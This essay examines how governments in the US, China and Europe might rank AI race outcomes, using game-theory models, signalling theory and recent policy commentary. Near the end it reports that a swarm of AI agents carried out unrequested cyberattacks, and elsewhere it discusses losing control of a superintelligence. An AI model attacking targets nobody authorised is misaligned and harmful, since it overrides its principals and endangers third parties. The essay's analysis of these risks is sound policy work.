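# How the United States, China and Europe Rank AI Outcomes and Risks: The Evidence

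## The outcomes governments could rank and the evidence of a ranking

The United States, China and the European Union all have official plans for artificial intelligence (AI), and officials in all three have warned that the most capable systems could do great harm. Campaigners and some scientists want governments to limit those systems jointly. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on technological risks, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. The ban would last until the public strongly supports building superintelligence and scientists broadly agree that developers can do so safely. Whether governments could agree on such limits depends partly on what they want, such as whether Washington and Beijing would each rather that both hold back or that only the other does.

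*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical reply to the call for a ban. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, argued that a unilateral American halt would give China an enormous advantage. It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had just announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than 53 billion dollars of investment. This argument is only about the United States stopping alone, which hardly anyone on either side of the debate wants. It doesn't show whether a government would prefer a joint stop to a joint race. A government that dreads stopping alone could prefer either, and negotiating with it would be very different in each case.

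### Four outcomes and four games

If two governments can each either limit the development of the most capable AI or press ahead, there are four possible outcomes for each government. Under mutual restraint, both limit development. Under mutual racing, both press ahead. When only one presses ahead, it has a unilateral lead and the other falls behind. A government's ranking is the order in which it prefers these four outcomes.

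*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, describes four possible outcomes for autonomous weapons. If both sides enforce a verifiable limit, they keep rough military parity and run less risk of accidental escalation. If one side accelerates alone, it gains prestige and a decisive advantage in the air, its best outcome. If it limits itself while the rival secretly builds drone swarms, it loses the region and its leaders take the blame, its worst outcome by far. If both accelerate, they enter a costly and dangerous arms race. Ranking these outcomes differently changes the strategic problem. The names in the table come from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, and the rankings come from *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985), which applies them to relations between states in general.

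| Game | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Unilateral lead | Mutual restraint | Mutual racing | Falling behind |
| Stag hunt | Mutual restraint | Unilateral lead | Mutual racing | Falling behind |
| Chicken | Unilateral lead | Mutual restraint | Falling behind | Mutual racing |
| Deadlock (one version) | Unilateral lead | Mutual racing | Mutual restraint | Falling behind |

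In a prisoner's dilemma, both governments would gain from an agreement, but each does better by cheating whatever the other does, so a deal needs inspection and some penalty for cheating. In a stag hunt, neither wants to cheat if the other complies. The obstacle is doubt about whether the other will, so a deal depends mostly on reassurance. In chicken, both sides fear mutual racing most, which makes a deal attractive, but each may keep racing in the hope that the other will back down.

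Deadlock occurs when at least one of the two governments prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint. They then have no common gain to negotiate over, and better inspectors will not create one. Oye thought scholars overlooked this possibility because it is dull. He cited the medical maxim that a student who hears hoofbeats should think of horses before zebras, and advised analysts who see conflict to consider deadlock before asking why two states missed a shared interest.

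Europe fits the table less well. Roussel and colleagues justify a two-player model by the concentration of computing infrastructure and talent, and few people would name a European government as one of the two players. Europeans can still rank the outcomes, but they are often ranking what they would have to live with if the United States and China raced, or if one of them pulled ahead.

Most published models of an AI race assume a ranking of outcomes and derive the countries' choices from it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, models two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated path to AI that can replace people at most economic and military tasks. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from accelerating alone exceeds the shared loss from a disaster,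 and a stag hunt if the loss is larger. Deadlock, in which both countries prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, cannot occur in this model, because each country has an even chance of finishing first whether both accelerate or both are cautious, and accelerating adds danger.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), by contrast, models each round as a deadlock game, in which a player earns 2.4 as the only unsafe developer, 2 when both are unsafe, 1 when both are safe and 0.6 as the only safe one. Over the whole race, two safe players do better than two unsafe ones only if the accumulated risk of disaster can exceed about 13 percent. Researchers chose the payoffs in both models, so the models are useful for working out what follows from a ranking but are not evidence that any government holds it.

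### Wanting an outcome and choosing a policy

Governments announce policies but seldom say how they rank outcomes. Frieden (1999), in *Actors and Preferences in International Relations*, explains why a policy is a poor guide to a ranking. He defines a preference as an actor's ranking of outcomes. A strategy, which other scholars sometimes call a policy preference, is how the actor tries to get as close as it can to the outcome it likes best, given what it expects others to do.

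His example is a firm that wants protection from imports. It prefers a quota (a cap on the quantity of imports) to a tariff (a tax on imports), and a tariff to no protection. The government likes free trade but also likes to satisfy constituents, so it would grant the firm a tariff but refuse a quota. The firm therefore requests a tariff and gets it. An observer who infers preferences from these actions will wrongly conclude that the firm prefers tariffs to quotas and that the government likes tariffs.

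Observers of governments and AI can make the same mistake. A government whose first choice is mutual restraint, but which is sure its rival would never admit inspectors, will pay for data centers, restrict exports of advanced chips, and refuse a treaty it expects the other side to break. A government in deadlock would do the same. In every row of the table except chicken, a government prefers mutual racing to falling behind, so it will race if it expects its rival to. It may also race because it doubts the danger, whatever it thinks of a lead. A race in progress is therefore compatible with three different rankings, one of which puts mutual restraint first.

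Frieden calls it a sin of commission to infer what actors wanted directly from an outcome. He warns equally against blaming everything on mistrust and the lack of a world government without asking whether the parties wanted incompatible things. His first warning is in slight tension with Oye's maxim about hoofbeats. The maxim is reasonable advice to check for deadlock first, but a record of racing without agreements cannot by itself confirm that deadlock is the explanation.

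A preference in one analysis may be a strategy in a wider one. The firm, for example, wants quotas only because they raise its profits. Likewise, a government may want a lead in AI for its own sake, or because it expects the lead to bring security, growth or a firmer hold on power at home. Many realists, the school of international relations that puts power at the center, write as if states simply maximize power. Frieden replies that most of them also hold that international rivalry forces states to do so. In that case seeking power is a strategy, and the realists have yet to explain what states want it for.

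Lake and Powell (1999), in *A Strategic-Choice Approach*, which opens the same volume, make a similar point about relative advantage, meaning being stronger than a rival rather than better off in absolute terms. Theorists have built models in which states care only about their own absolute gains but still worry when a rival gains more, because their setting gives them reason to. A government that seeks a lead in AI purely for safety should lose interest in it once its rival's restraint is credible and open to inspection, while a government that values the lead itself will still want it.

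Frieden lists assumption, observation and deduction from theory as ways to establish a ranking. He favors deduction but admits that scholars have few theories that predict what a whole nation will want. Assumption works when the order is hardly in doubt. For example, a nuclear power in a crisis presumably prefers victory without war to victory with war, and either of those to defeat. The order of AI outcomes is in dispute, so that leaves observation. The weakness of observation that Frieden stresses most is that whatever a government does or says already includes its guess about how others will react.

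### Cheap talk, costly signals and revealed preference

A job applicant tells an interviewer that she wants this post more than any other. That is cheap talk, a statement that requires no sacrifice or commitment from the speaker. It may be true, but applicants who would rather work elsewhere say it too, so the interviewer learns nothing from it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, proved something similar for states in a simple bargaining model. If a rival demanded less from governments that announced they would fight, every government would make that announcement, whether or not it was willing to fight, and the rival, knowing this, would ignore it.

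He illustrates the problem with July 1914. On July 21 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. Such warnings had little effect on Germany's leaders, who knew that Russia had reason to bluff. Three days earlier Secretary of State Jagow had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." But Russia's warning was sincere. A government's warning about catastrophic AI risk may also be sincere, even if the government gave up nothing to make it. But the warning alone cannot show whether the government ranks mutual restraint first or only says it does.

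If the applicant turns down another offer before hearing back, she sends a costly signal, which is an act that someone with different aims would lose too much by copying. Fearon's list for states includes building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad and making it politically damaging at home to break a promise. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) sorts such acts into sinking costs, where a leader takes a loss at the outset, and tying hands, where the leader arranges to take a loss later if the promise is broken. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, has applied the idea to AI. Its examples of tying hands include public commitments to test and evaluate models, and its examples of sunk costs include licensing requirements and large investments in testing facilities.

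Expense alone does not show how a government ranks outcomes. A government that wants a lead and one that only fears falling behind would both pay for a giant computing cluster, so the purchase does not distinguish them. To rule out one type of government, an observer needs to see an action that would be a greater burden for that type.

Even a well-designed signal may not stay reliable. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, and they identify two obstacles. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a sacrifice that looks large today may look trivial beside what a government could gain once AI has made it dominant. An aggressive government could make the sacrifice, wait, and then break its word. The second, the type shift problem, is that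 intentions change, because officials leave office and because people may come to want domination once they can achieve it. Patell and Guest are more hopeful where adversaries doubt that such dominance is possible, since smaller gestures might reassure them. Still, both problems are reasons not to assume that a government would keep its 2026 ranking if it gained overwhelming power.

Revealed preference infers what people value from their choices instead of their statements. A man says he would love to live near his office, but every year he renews the lease on a larger apartment an hour away. He gives up two hours a day for that apartment, so an observer can infer that he values space over a short commute. This inference holds only if he could have rented near the office. If no landlord there would accept his dog, his lease shows very little about how he weighs space against commuting. Similarly,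 a government has not rejected a verifiable joint limit if it has never had the option of one.

### The five kinds of evidence

Officials, usually from several ministries, write strategy documents, and a leader approves them. Their readers include the agencies that must carry them out, domestic industry, allies and rivals. Because adding a priority is easy, drafters tend to include everybody's. They can promise leadership, safety, jobs and international cooperation on the same page without admitting that these goals might conflict. The documents therefore make goals look more compatible than they are, and a reader looking for a particular priority will nearly always find it. They are more informative where drafters had to choose which goal gives way when two conflict, and which tasks get a deadline and a responsible agency. They also leave out whatever a government prefers to keep secret,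 which probably makes military aims look smaller than they are.

Leaders and their speechwriters tailor statements to their audience. They are likely to talk about shared risks at a summit abroad and about national strength at a party congress or a campaign rally. Because they tend to say what the audience wants to hear, a remark that displeases the audience deserves extra weight. Leaders risk almost nothing by making a statement unless they stake their reputation on it, and even then the risk may be small here. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the breach seemed to benefit the United States. Leaders also conceal their intentions. In 1914 the German chancellor pretended to go along with British proposals for mediation because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor.

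Budgets and trade decisions cost money, so they are the natural place to look for revealed preferences. Legislatures and finance ministries make the budgets, and export officials decide who may buy what. Their audience is mostly the domestic industries and voters who gain or lose from these decisions. Building computing capacity costs much more than writing a safety rule, so comparing sums will exaggerate how far a government puts capability above caution. In the United States, Patell and Guest observe, private companies currently seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to develop very powerful AI. Company spending is weak evidence of a government's ranking, though a rival may not see it that way. Patell and Guest cite research on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go. The research found that Chinese military researchers consistently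 connected the company's abilities with American state power.

A government that gives up export revenue by restricting trade to slow a rival shows that it cares about its relative position, but not whether it wants to gain a lead or avoid falling behind.

Diplomats choose negotiating positions to influence the other side, knowing that third countries and the home public are also listening. A government that is confident its rival will refuse a sweeping ban can propose one and improve its reputation without giving anything up. More often, though, governments sound tougher than they are, because a negotiator who admits to wanting a deal badly will get a worse one. Frieden notes that a country that wants compromise over disputed territory may sound intransigent because it thinks this will move the talks along. Governments can also sound more conciliatory than they are. German leaders made many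 peace offers in the 1930s, and a scholar who took them at face value would conclude that Germany wanted the status quo. A government's response to a workable and verifiable offer from a rival would be far better evidence of what it wants, because refusing would mean giving up something real, but such offers are rare.

Academics, pollsters and campaign groups survey officials, experts or the public. Respondents give up nothing by answering, and anonymity removes some of the pressure to posture, so officials may be franker in a questionnaire than in public. But respondents seldom make the decisions, and the wording of a question can determine the result. Roussel and colleagues report a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said that developers should not build superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. That result doesn't show what the same people would want if China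 kept trying to build it.

During the Cold War, Plous (1985) tried to measure the kind of ranking shown in the table. *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* combined survey data from the United States Senate, answers from people standing in for the Soviet political elite, and a review of both governments' declarations on nuclear arms. The results fitted what Plous called a perceptual dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each superpower put mutual disarmament first but believed that the other's first choice was to arm alone. If that was right, the two governments were racing because each had the other's ranking wrong. But the evidence for the Soviet ranking came from stand-ins and public declarations, and anyone studying Beijing's ranking today faces much the same lack of direct evidence.

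## Four accounts of what governments want from AI

A government's behavior seldom reveals how it ranks AI outcomes, so writers on AI and international politics mostly reason from a general view of what states want. Some think governments put relative advantage first and will accept serious danger to get it. Others think governments would choose mutual restraint if they believed the danger was real and trusted their rival. Many China specialists think Beijing cares more about growth, technological sovereignty and regime security than about either relative advantage or mutual restraint. Some political scientists doubt that a government has a settled ranking. Few people hold any of these views in a pure form, and some writers provide evidence for several.

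### Relative advantage first

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from a world with no central authority, where states can't count on anyone else to protect them. They therefore rely on their own strength and "seek to preserve their relative power." The paper argues that their motive is security rather than a desire to dominate.

AI could change which countries are powerful. If AI agents can do the work of a skilled workforce, a country's economic weight will depend partly on how many advanced chips it has to run them on. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could, for example, destroy a rival's critical infrastructure by cyberattack but would still have to fear its nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer have to fear retaliation, because it could locate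 the rival's submarines and mobile launchers or shoot down its missiles. A state might gain such a monopoly by letting AI do AI research without people. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of one AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if that made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would fit into a year, and the first state to do this might stay ahead indefinitely.

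They also think that people who started such a process at full speed would probably lose control of it, but they expect governments to be tempted anyway. The Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. Officials in an AI race might likewise accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. The physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep the risk near Compton's figure. They don't expect a voluntary moratorium to achieve this, because armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger the moratorium.

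Other writers want the United States to seek the lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine," drawing heavily on Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of its competitor Anthropic. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive. He also thinks it would improve safety, since a country comfortably ahead could use part of its lead to do extra work on keeping AI under control. He does want limits on AI, but on the winner's terms. Under his plan, once China saw that it could not win, Washington would offer it noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for a nonproliferation regime. Amodei hopes that democracies can turn superiority in AI into a durable advantage, an "eternal 1991." The paper adds that the doctrine depends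 on the belief that whoever builds superintelligence can control it. Anyone who believes that will see much less conflict between leading and staying safe.

Leaders have talked in similar terms for years, though these statements don't commit them to anything. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would lead the world, a remark that *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) treats as typical of growing arms-race rhetoric. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Donald Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In a clip that the think tank Brookings (2026) played on a podcast, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race."

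The argument has a gap, however. Hendrycks and colleagues say that states want relative power for the sake of security, and a state with that motive should settle for a rival's verified restraint. They don't recommend racing for a monopoly either. They reject the "Manhattan Project" for AI that a congressional commission proposed in 2024, because China could see the site from space and would respond. They prefer a standoff in which each side threatens to sabotage the other's most dangerous projects. A commentator for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, also argues that an American monopoly on superintelligence might be as brief as the one on the atomic bomb, because Chinese developers are so close behind.

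This account differs from the others only if it means that governments want the lead even when the rival has credibly stopped. It then predicts that a government that is ahead will reject a joint limit it could verify, and that better evidence of danger will make it more careful but won't make it stop.

### Restraint, given belief and trust

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to build superintelligence is self-defeating even if one grants nearly all of what advocates of racing claim. It assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

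One reason is the risk of war. If an American project could disarm every rival, a nuclear-armed rival would have a strong reason to attack it before it succeeded. Washington could avoid such an attack only if China had not noticed the importance of superintelligence, the project stayed secret, or China thought it might win. But if China hasn't noticed, there is nobody to race. Secrecy is unlikely for a project that needs enormous data centers. And if China thinks it can win, the race is too close for anybody to slow down for safety. Chinese spying doesn't help, because China would keep pace if it could steal the finished system and would have more reason to attack if it couldn't.

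Even without a war, the winner might lose control of its AI system. An AI system could overpower every army and every other AI system only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when methods of control are most likely to fail. If the winner did keep control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country, and could use it to end the American democracy that the project was meant to defend.

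Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting ranking as a stag hunt, with payoffs of 10 to each side for mutual restraint, 2 for a unilateral lead, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for falling behind. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one in nine, which is why they think even very imperfect inspection could work. This conclusion depends heavily on the payoff for mutual restraint. If it were 3 instead of 10, holding back would make sense only for a government that thought its rival more likely than not to hold back too.

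They also show how a government that cares only about survival could end up racing. Suppose Washington sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers a Chinese victory as bad as a loss of control, it will build. If inspections cut the 20 percent to 5, it will stop, whereas a government that wants the lead for its own sake would carry on.

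Roussel and colleagues work out how bad a catastrophe must look to states before pausing is the better choice. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and let the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence exceed that, since it would hurt the developer as well as the rival. In their model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If the perceived harm is high enough, both states pause whatever the other does. If it is low, both race, even when each admits that this will probably end in ruin. Between these extremes, there is one range where each state will pause if it trusts the other to, and another where the leader pauses but the laggard does not, because it sees a chance to overtake. Pausing becomes easier as the winner's advantage shrinks, and harder when states are sure that superintelligence is achievable.

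*The Selfish Moratorium*, a companion essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the costs. This may concede too much, since distrust alone could produce the same investment and rhetoric.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, questions the grounds for the distrust. *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." In a passage that Amadori and colleagues reproduce, he nevertheless calls it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader hold its advantage indefinitely. He argues that Americans are reacting to a Chinese effort that they have largely imagined, and may provoke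 a real one.

Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argues that Chinese leaders also hear the warnings American companies aim at Washington. If those leaders come to believe that the loser of an AI race faces permanent subjugation, they will try to catch up, or to stop everyone, perhaps by disrupting chip production.

This account is hard to refute because it describes what governments would do if they believed more strongly in the risk of losing control and had more trust in inspection. Katzke and Futerman also assume that states put survival first, which leaves out a government that wants dominance. Still, the account predicts that governments will become more willing to accept limits as their officials worry more about loss of control and as inspection improves. A government convinced that the risk is real and that inspection works should accept limits even if it is ahead.

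### Growth, self-reliance and a hold on power

Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence about China also supports a different idea, that leaders in Beijing may not be thinking much about the four outcomes. In the second half of 2025, he and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that China did not appear to be racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or outperform people at most mental tasks. They reported that most of the government's influential advisers saw current methods as a promising step toward AGI but probably not enough to reach it. The leadership had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The government's main aim was to spread AI through the economy and move away from low-cost exports.

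Several specialists gave similar assessments in a May 2026 Transformer article, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that the Communist Party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead. On that view, AI serves several goals, including the party's own security. A serious state-led attempt at AGI would require centralized computing power, and the government has made no concerted move to centralize it. China's top planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Investment is also much smaller than in the United States. The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised around 2 billion dollars, while Microsoft alone had put 13 billion into OpenAI.

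Other observers see more ambition in China. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, from April 2025, presents the disagreement as a dialogue between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Believer opens by arguing that China's senior leaders have backed AI heavily for at least a decade. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all spoken of pursuing AGI. In January 2026, speakers from the country's best-known developers attended AGI-Next, a summit hosted by Zhipu and Tsinghua University (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*).

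Part of the dispute is about definitions. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, on that summer's World AI Conference, found that Chinese developers define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian advises anyone asking whether China takes AGI seriously to first define AGI and specify whom they mean by "China." Qian thinks the opening of a Shanghai bar called "AGI Bar" shows only that the term is good for business.

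The skeptics seem to be right about the government, at least judging by its public behavior. But that behavior doesn't show that Beijing would rank growth above a lead in AI if it had to choose. Advisers who think AGI is far off could change their minds about the technology within months and still want the same things. Scarcity may also explain China's emphasis on adoption. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power wouldn't make sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital than American ones. If so, the emphasis on adoption is weak evidence of what Beijing would choose with more chips.

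The account also applies outside China. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* separates military victory in AI from economic victory, which is "more like racing to secure oil rather than building nuclear weapons." David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology instead of China's. Phenomenal World (2025) describes the corresponding change in policy, from guarding advanced chips to exporting them along with data storage and models. A European government that funds its own AI industry because it dislikes depending on American suppliers would also fit this account, even if it never expects to lead.

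If these aims come first, we should expect a government to spend on adoption and domestic supply before the most capable systems, and to sell to a rival when the sale is profitable. We should also expect it to accept limits that cost its economy little and refuse expensive ones, and the rival's restraint should affect that decision only slightly. This last prediction most clearly separates this account from the restraint account.

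### No settled ranking

The accounts so far treat each government as a single actor. Andrew Moravcsik's *Taking Preferences Seriously* (1997) instead treats the state as an institution that represents some groups in society and not others. What the state wants abroad depends on what those groups want, so it has a ranking at any given moment, but that ranking changes when other groups gain influence. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, describes a model of governmental politics in which officials with different jobs, information and stakes bargain with one another. The resulting policy may be nobody's first choice, and the government need not have a ranking at all.

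A simple case shows how a government could lack one. Suppose three agencies settle policy by majority and compare three outcomes.

| Agency | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Unilateral lead | Mutual racing | Mutual restraint |
| Safety | Mutual restraint | Unilateral lead | Mutual racing |
| Commerce | Mutual racing | Mutual restraint | Unilateral lead |

Commerce ranks a lead last because keeping one means banning sales to the rival. Defense and safety prefer a lead to mutual racing, defense and commerce prefer mutual racing to restraint, and safety and commerce prefer restraint to a lead. Each agency's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences are circular, so the policy depends on which two options the government compares. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century.

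The American record offers some support. According to Transformer, officials under Joe Biden feared that the first country to reach AGI would gain permanent dominance, and they restricted China's access to advanced chips. Trump's administration still spoke of a race but reversed much of the policy. Several of his officials doubted that AGI was close, and many of his AI appointees had ties to technology investors who wanted fewer rules and wider exports. Anthropic asked for tighter export controls, while the chipmaker Nvidia called them misguided. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that Washington has not raced consistently.

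Companies also contributed to the fear. Transformer reports that in 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that OpenAI has since argued that copyright rules on training data would hurt the United States in the race. When Wang was chief executive of Scale AI, a company with Pentagon contracts, he ran an advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War." A few months later he coauthored *Superintelligence Strategy*. None of this proves bad faith, and Transformer has an interest of its own, since its main funder also paid for work at RAND and CSET, two of the research centers it names as influences on Biden's policy.

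Commercial interest probably doesn't explain everything either. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a literature review, traces the framing largely to securitization, the process in which officials come to treat an issue as a threat to national security. Lobbyists who invoke China succeed because officials already worry about China, which suggests that the people bargaining over policy may share an underlying preference. In Allison's own case, President Kennedy's advisers argued over whether to use an air strike or a blockade, but they agreed that the Soviet missiles had to leave Cuba.

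This account can explain almost any policy after the fact, so to be worth testing, it has to predict when policy will change. If it is right, reversals should follow elections, new appointments and successful lobbying more closely than they follow news about AI's dangers or rival countries, and agencies of the same government should pursue incompatible aims at the same time.

### Where the accounts disagree

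No single event is likely to decide between these accounts, and Washington, Beijing and the European capitals may fit different ones. They disagree on the following points:

- **Motive or disbelief.** A government may race because it wants the lead or because it thinks the danger is remote. Only in the second case should evidence of danger change its course.
- **Which goal gives way.** American, Chinese and European documents all list several aims, and the accounts differ on which one drafters sacrifice when two conflict.
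- **Misuse and loss of control.** If governments do more about misuse, they may simply find it more believable, or they may prefer dangers they can reduce without slowing down.
- **Money.** Budgets could favor the most capable systems, everyday adoption or safety.
- **The price of an advantage.** Export decisions show how much income from chip sales a government will give up to slow a rival.
- **Offers and refusals.** The accounts expect different answers to a limit that both sides could verify.
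- **Private views.** Officials who answer anonymously may rank the outcomes differently from the governments they serve.

Each account would be in trouble if the record showed a particular kind of behavior:

| Account | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Relative advantage first | A government that is ahead accepts a verified joint limit and gives up a lead it could have kept |
| Restraint, given belief and trust | A government whose leaders believe the danger is grave refuses a limit they could verify and expect the rival to keep |
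| Growth, self-reliance and a hold on power | A government takes a large economic loss, with no gain in independence or security at home, only to get ahead or to prevent a catastrophe |
| No settled ranking | The same priorities survive changes of leader, agency and lobby, even when keeping them is expensive |

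## Whether governments race because they want a lead or because they doubt the danger

A government may build AI as fast as it can because it values a lead enough to accept a serious risk of catastrophe, or because it dreads a catastrophe but thinks one very unlikely. Simple arithmetic shows how much risk each kind of government would accept.

### The risk at which restraint becomes the better choice

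Suppose a government can have mutual restraint if it wants it, and expects to gain a lead if it presses ahead. Let *V* be the value of the lead, *W* the value of mutual restraint, *C* the loss in a catastrophe, and *p* the chance that pressing ahead causes one. Assume for now that restraint is safe. Pressing ahead brings *V* with probability 1 − *p* and a loss of *C* with probability *p*, so on average it is worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *pC*, which is the same as *V* − *p*(*V* + *C*). Restraint is worth *W* for certain. The government should therefore prefer restraint when

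*p* > (*V* − *W*)/(*V* + *C*).

The numerator is what the government gives up by settling for restraint, and the denominator is its total loss from a catastrophe, which includes both the damage and the lead it would otherwise have had.

Two hypothetical governments both value a lead at 100 and mutual restraint at 60. The fearful one puts the loss from a catastrophe at 900, and the relaxed one at 100.

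| | Fearful government | Relaxed government |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in a catastrophe (*C*) | 900 | 100 |
| Risk above which it prefers restraint | 4% | 20% |
| Its own estimate of the risk (*p*) | 1% | 10% |
| Average value of pressing ahead | 90 | 80 |
| Value of restraint | 60 | 60 |
| Choice | Lead | Lead |

Both governments press ahead, but the fearful one thinks a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as the relaxed one does, so their choice doesn't show that neither cares much about catastrophe. If the fearful government accepted the relaxed government's estimate of 10 percent, pressing ahead would be worth nothing to it and it would stop, whereas the relaxed government presses ahead at that same estimate.

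News about the lead can matter as much as news about the danger. If the fearful government decided that a lead would be brief and worth only 65, its threshold would fall to about 0.5 percent, and its estimate of 1 percent would be enough to stop it from racing. *V* therefore depends partly on what a government believes about how long a lead would last and what it would bring. A government that values mutual restraint above a lead, as in a stag hunt, would prefer mutual restraint even if there were no risk.

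### If restraint is unsafe or the rival goes ahead anyway

Restraint may not be safe, because developers could have an accident with existing systems or someone could run a secret project. If the chance of catastrophe under restraint is *r*, the threshold rises by *r*(*W* + *C*)/(*V* + *C*). For the fearful government, a 2 percent risk under restraint raises the threshold from 4 percent to about 5.9 percent. The added danger of pressing ahead then matters more than the total danger.

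A rival that would race regardless makes a bigger difference, because it rules out both mutual restraint and a unilateral lead. Suppose the fearful government values mutual racing at 30 and falling behind at 0, and thinks its rival, racing alone, has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Holding back is then worth −90, since the catastrophe would hit this government too. Racing is worth 30 − 930*p*, which is better if *p* is below about 12.9 percent. That threshold is about three times the 4 percent risk the government would accept to gain a lead, because holding back now means both falling behind and still facing the danger its rival creates.

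Abraham and colleagues set up much the same choice in their RAND model, where a country weighs the gain from accelerating alone against a shared cost *c*. The first country to build artificial general intelligence gets a payoff of *A* and the other gets *B*. Accelerating alone cuts the rival's chance of being first from 0.5 to *x*, so the gain is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25, the gain is 20. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is 10, but mutual restraint is stable if it is 30.

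In this model, the danger is as great when one country accelerates as when both do, so a country that expects its rival to accelerate always does so too. Abraham and colleagues note that this result could change if the danger were greater when both accelerated, as it probably would be.

The model wasn't built to separate belief from value, and it can't, because the cost *c* is a single number. A value of 30 could stand for a 3 percent chance of losing 1,000 or a 30 percent chance of losing 100. Both countries also have the same estimates of risk and reward, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limit of the model. Another version, in which the countries choose again each round until someone builds the technology, adds a belief about how soon that will happen. If it is likely to take many rounds, cooperation can last even when the prize is large, as long as both countries earn more in the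 meantime from developing at the normal pace than from accelerating together. If they think the technology is close, a country has more to gain by accelerating alone. A government could therefore race because it thinks the technology is near, even if it has no unusual desire for a lead.

### The September 2026 call to slow down

Governments rarely say whether they race because they want a lead or because they doubt the danger, but American politicians came close in September 2026. On September 12, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower improvement in what AI models can do, because AI was speeding up the development of its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.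 He proposed putting outside evaluators inside the companies, then setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

*Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) quotes a social media reply from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman also said he would delay OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. Delaying a listing costs a company more than a post does, though companies delay listings for many reasons.

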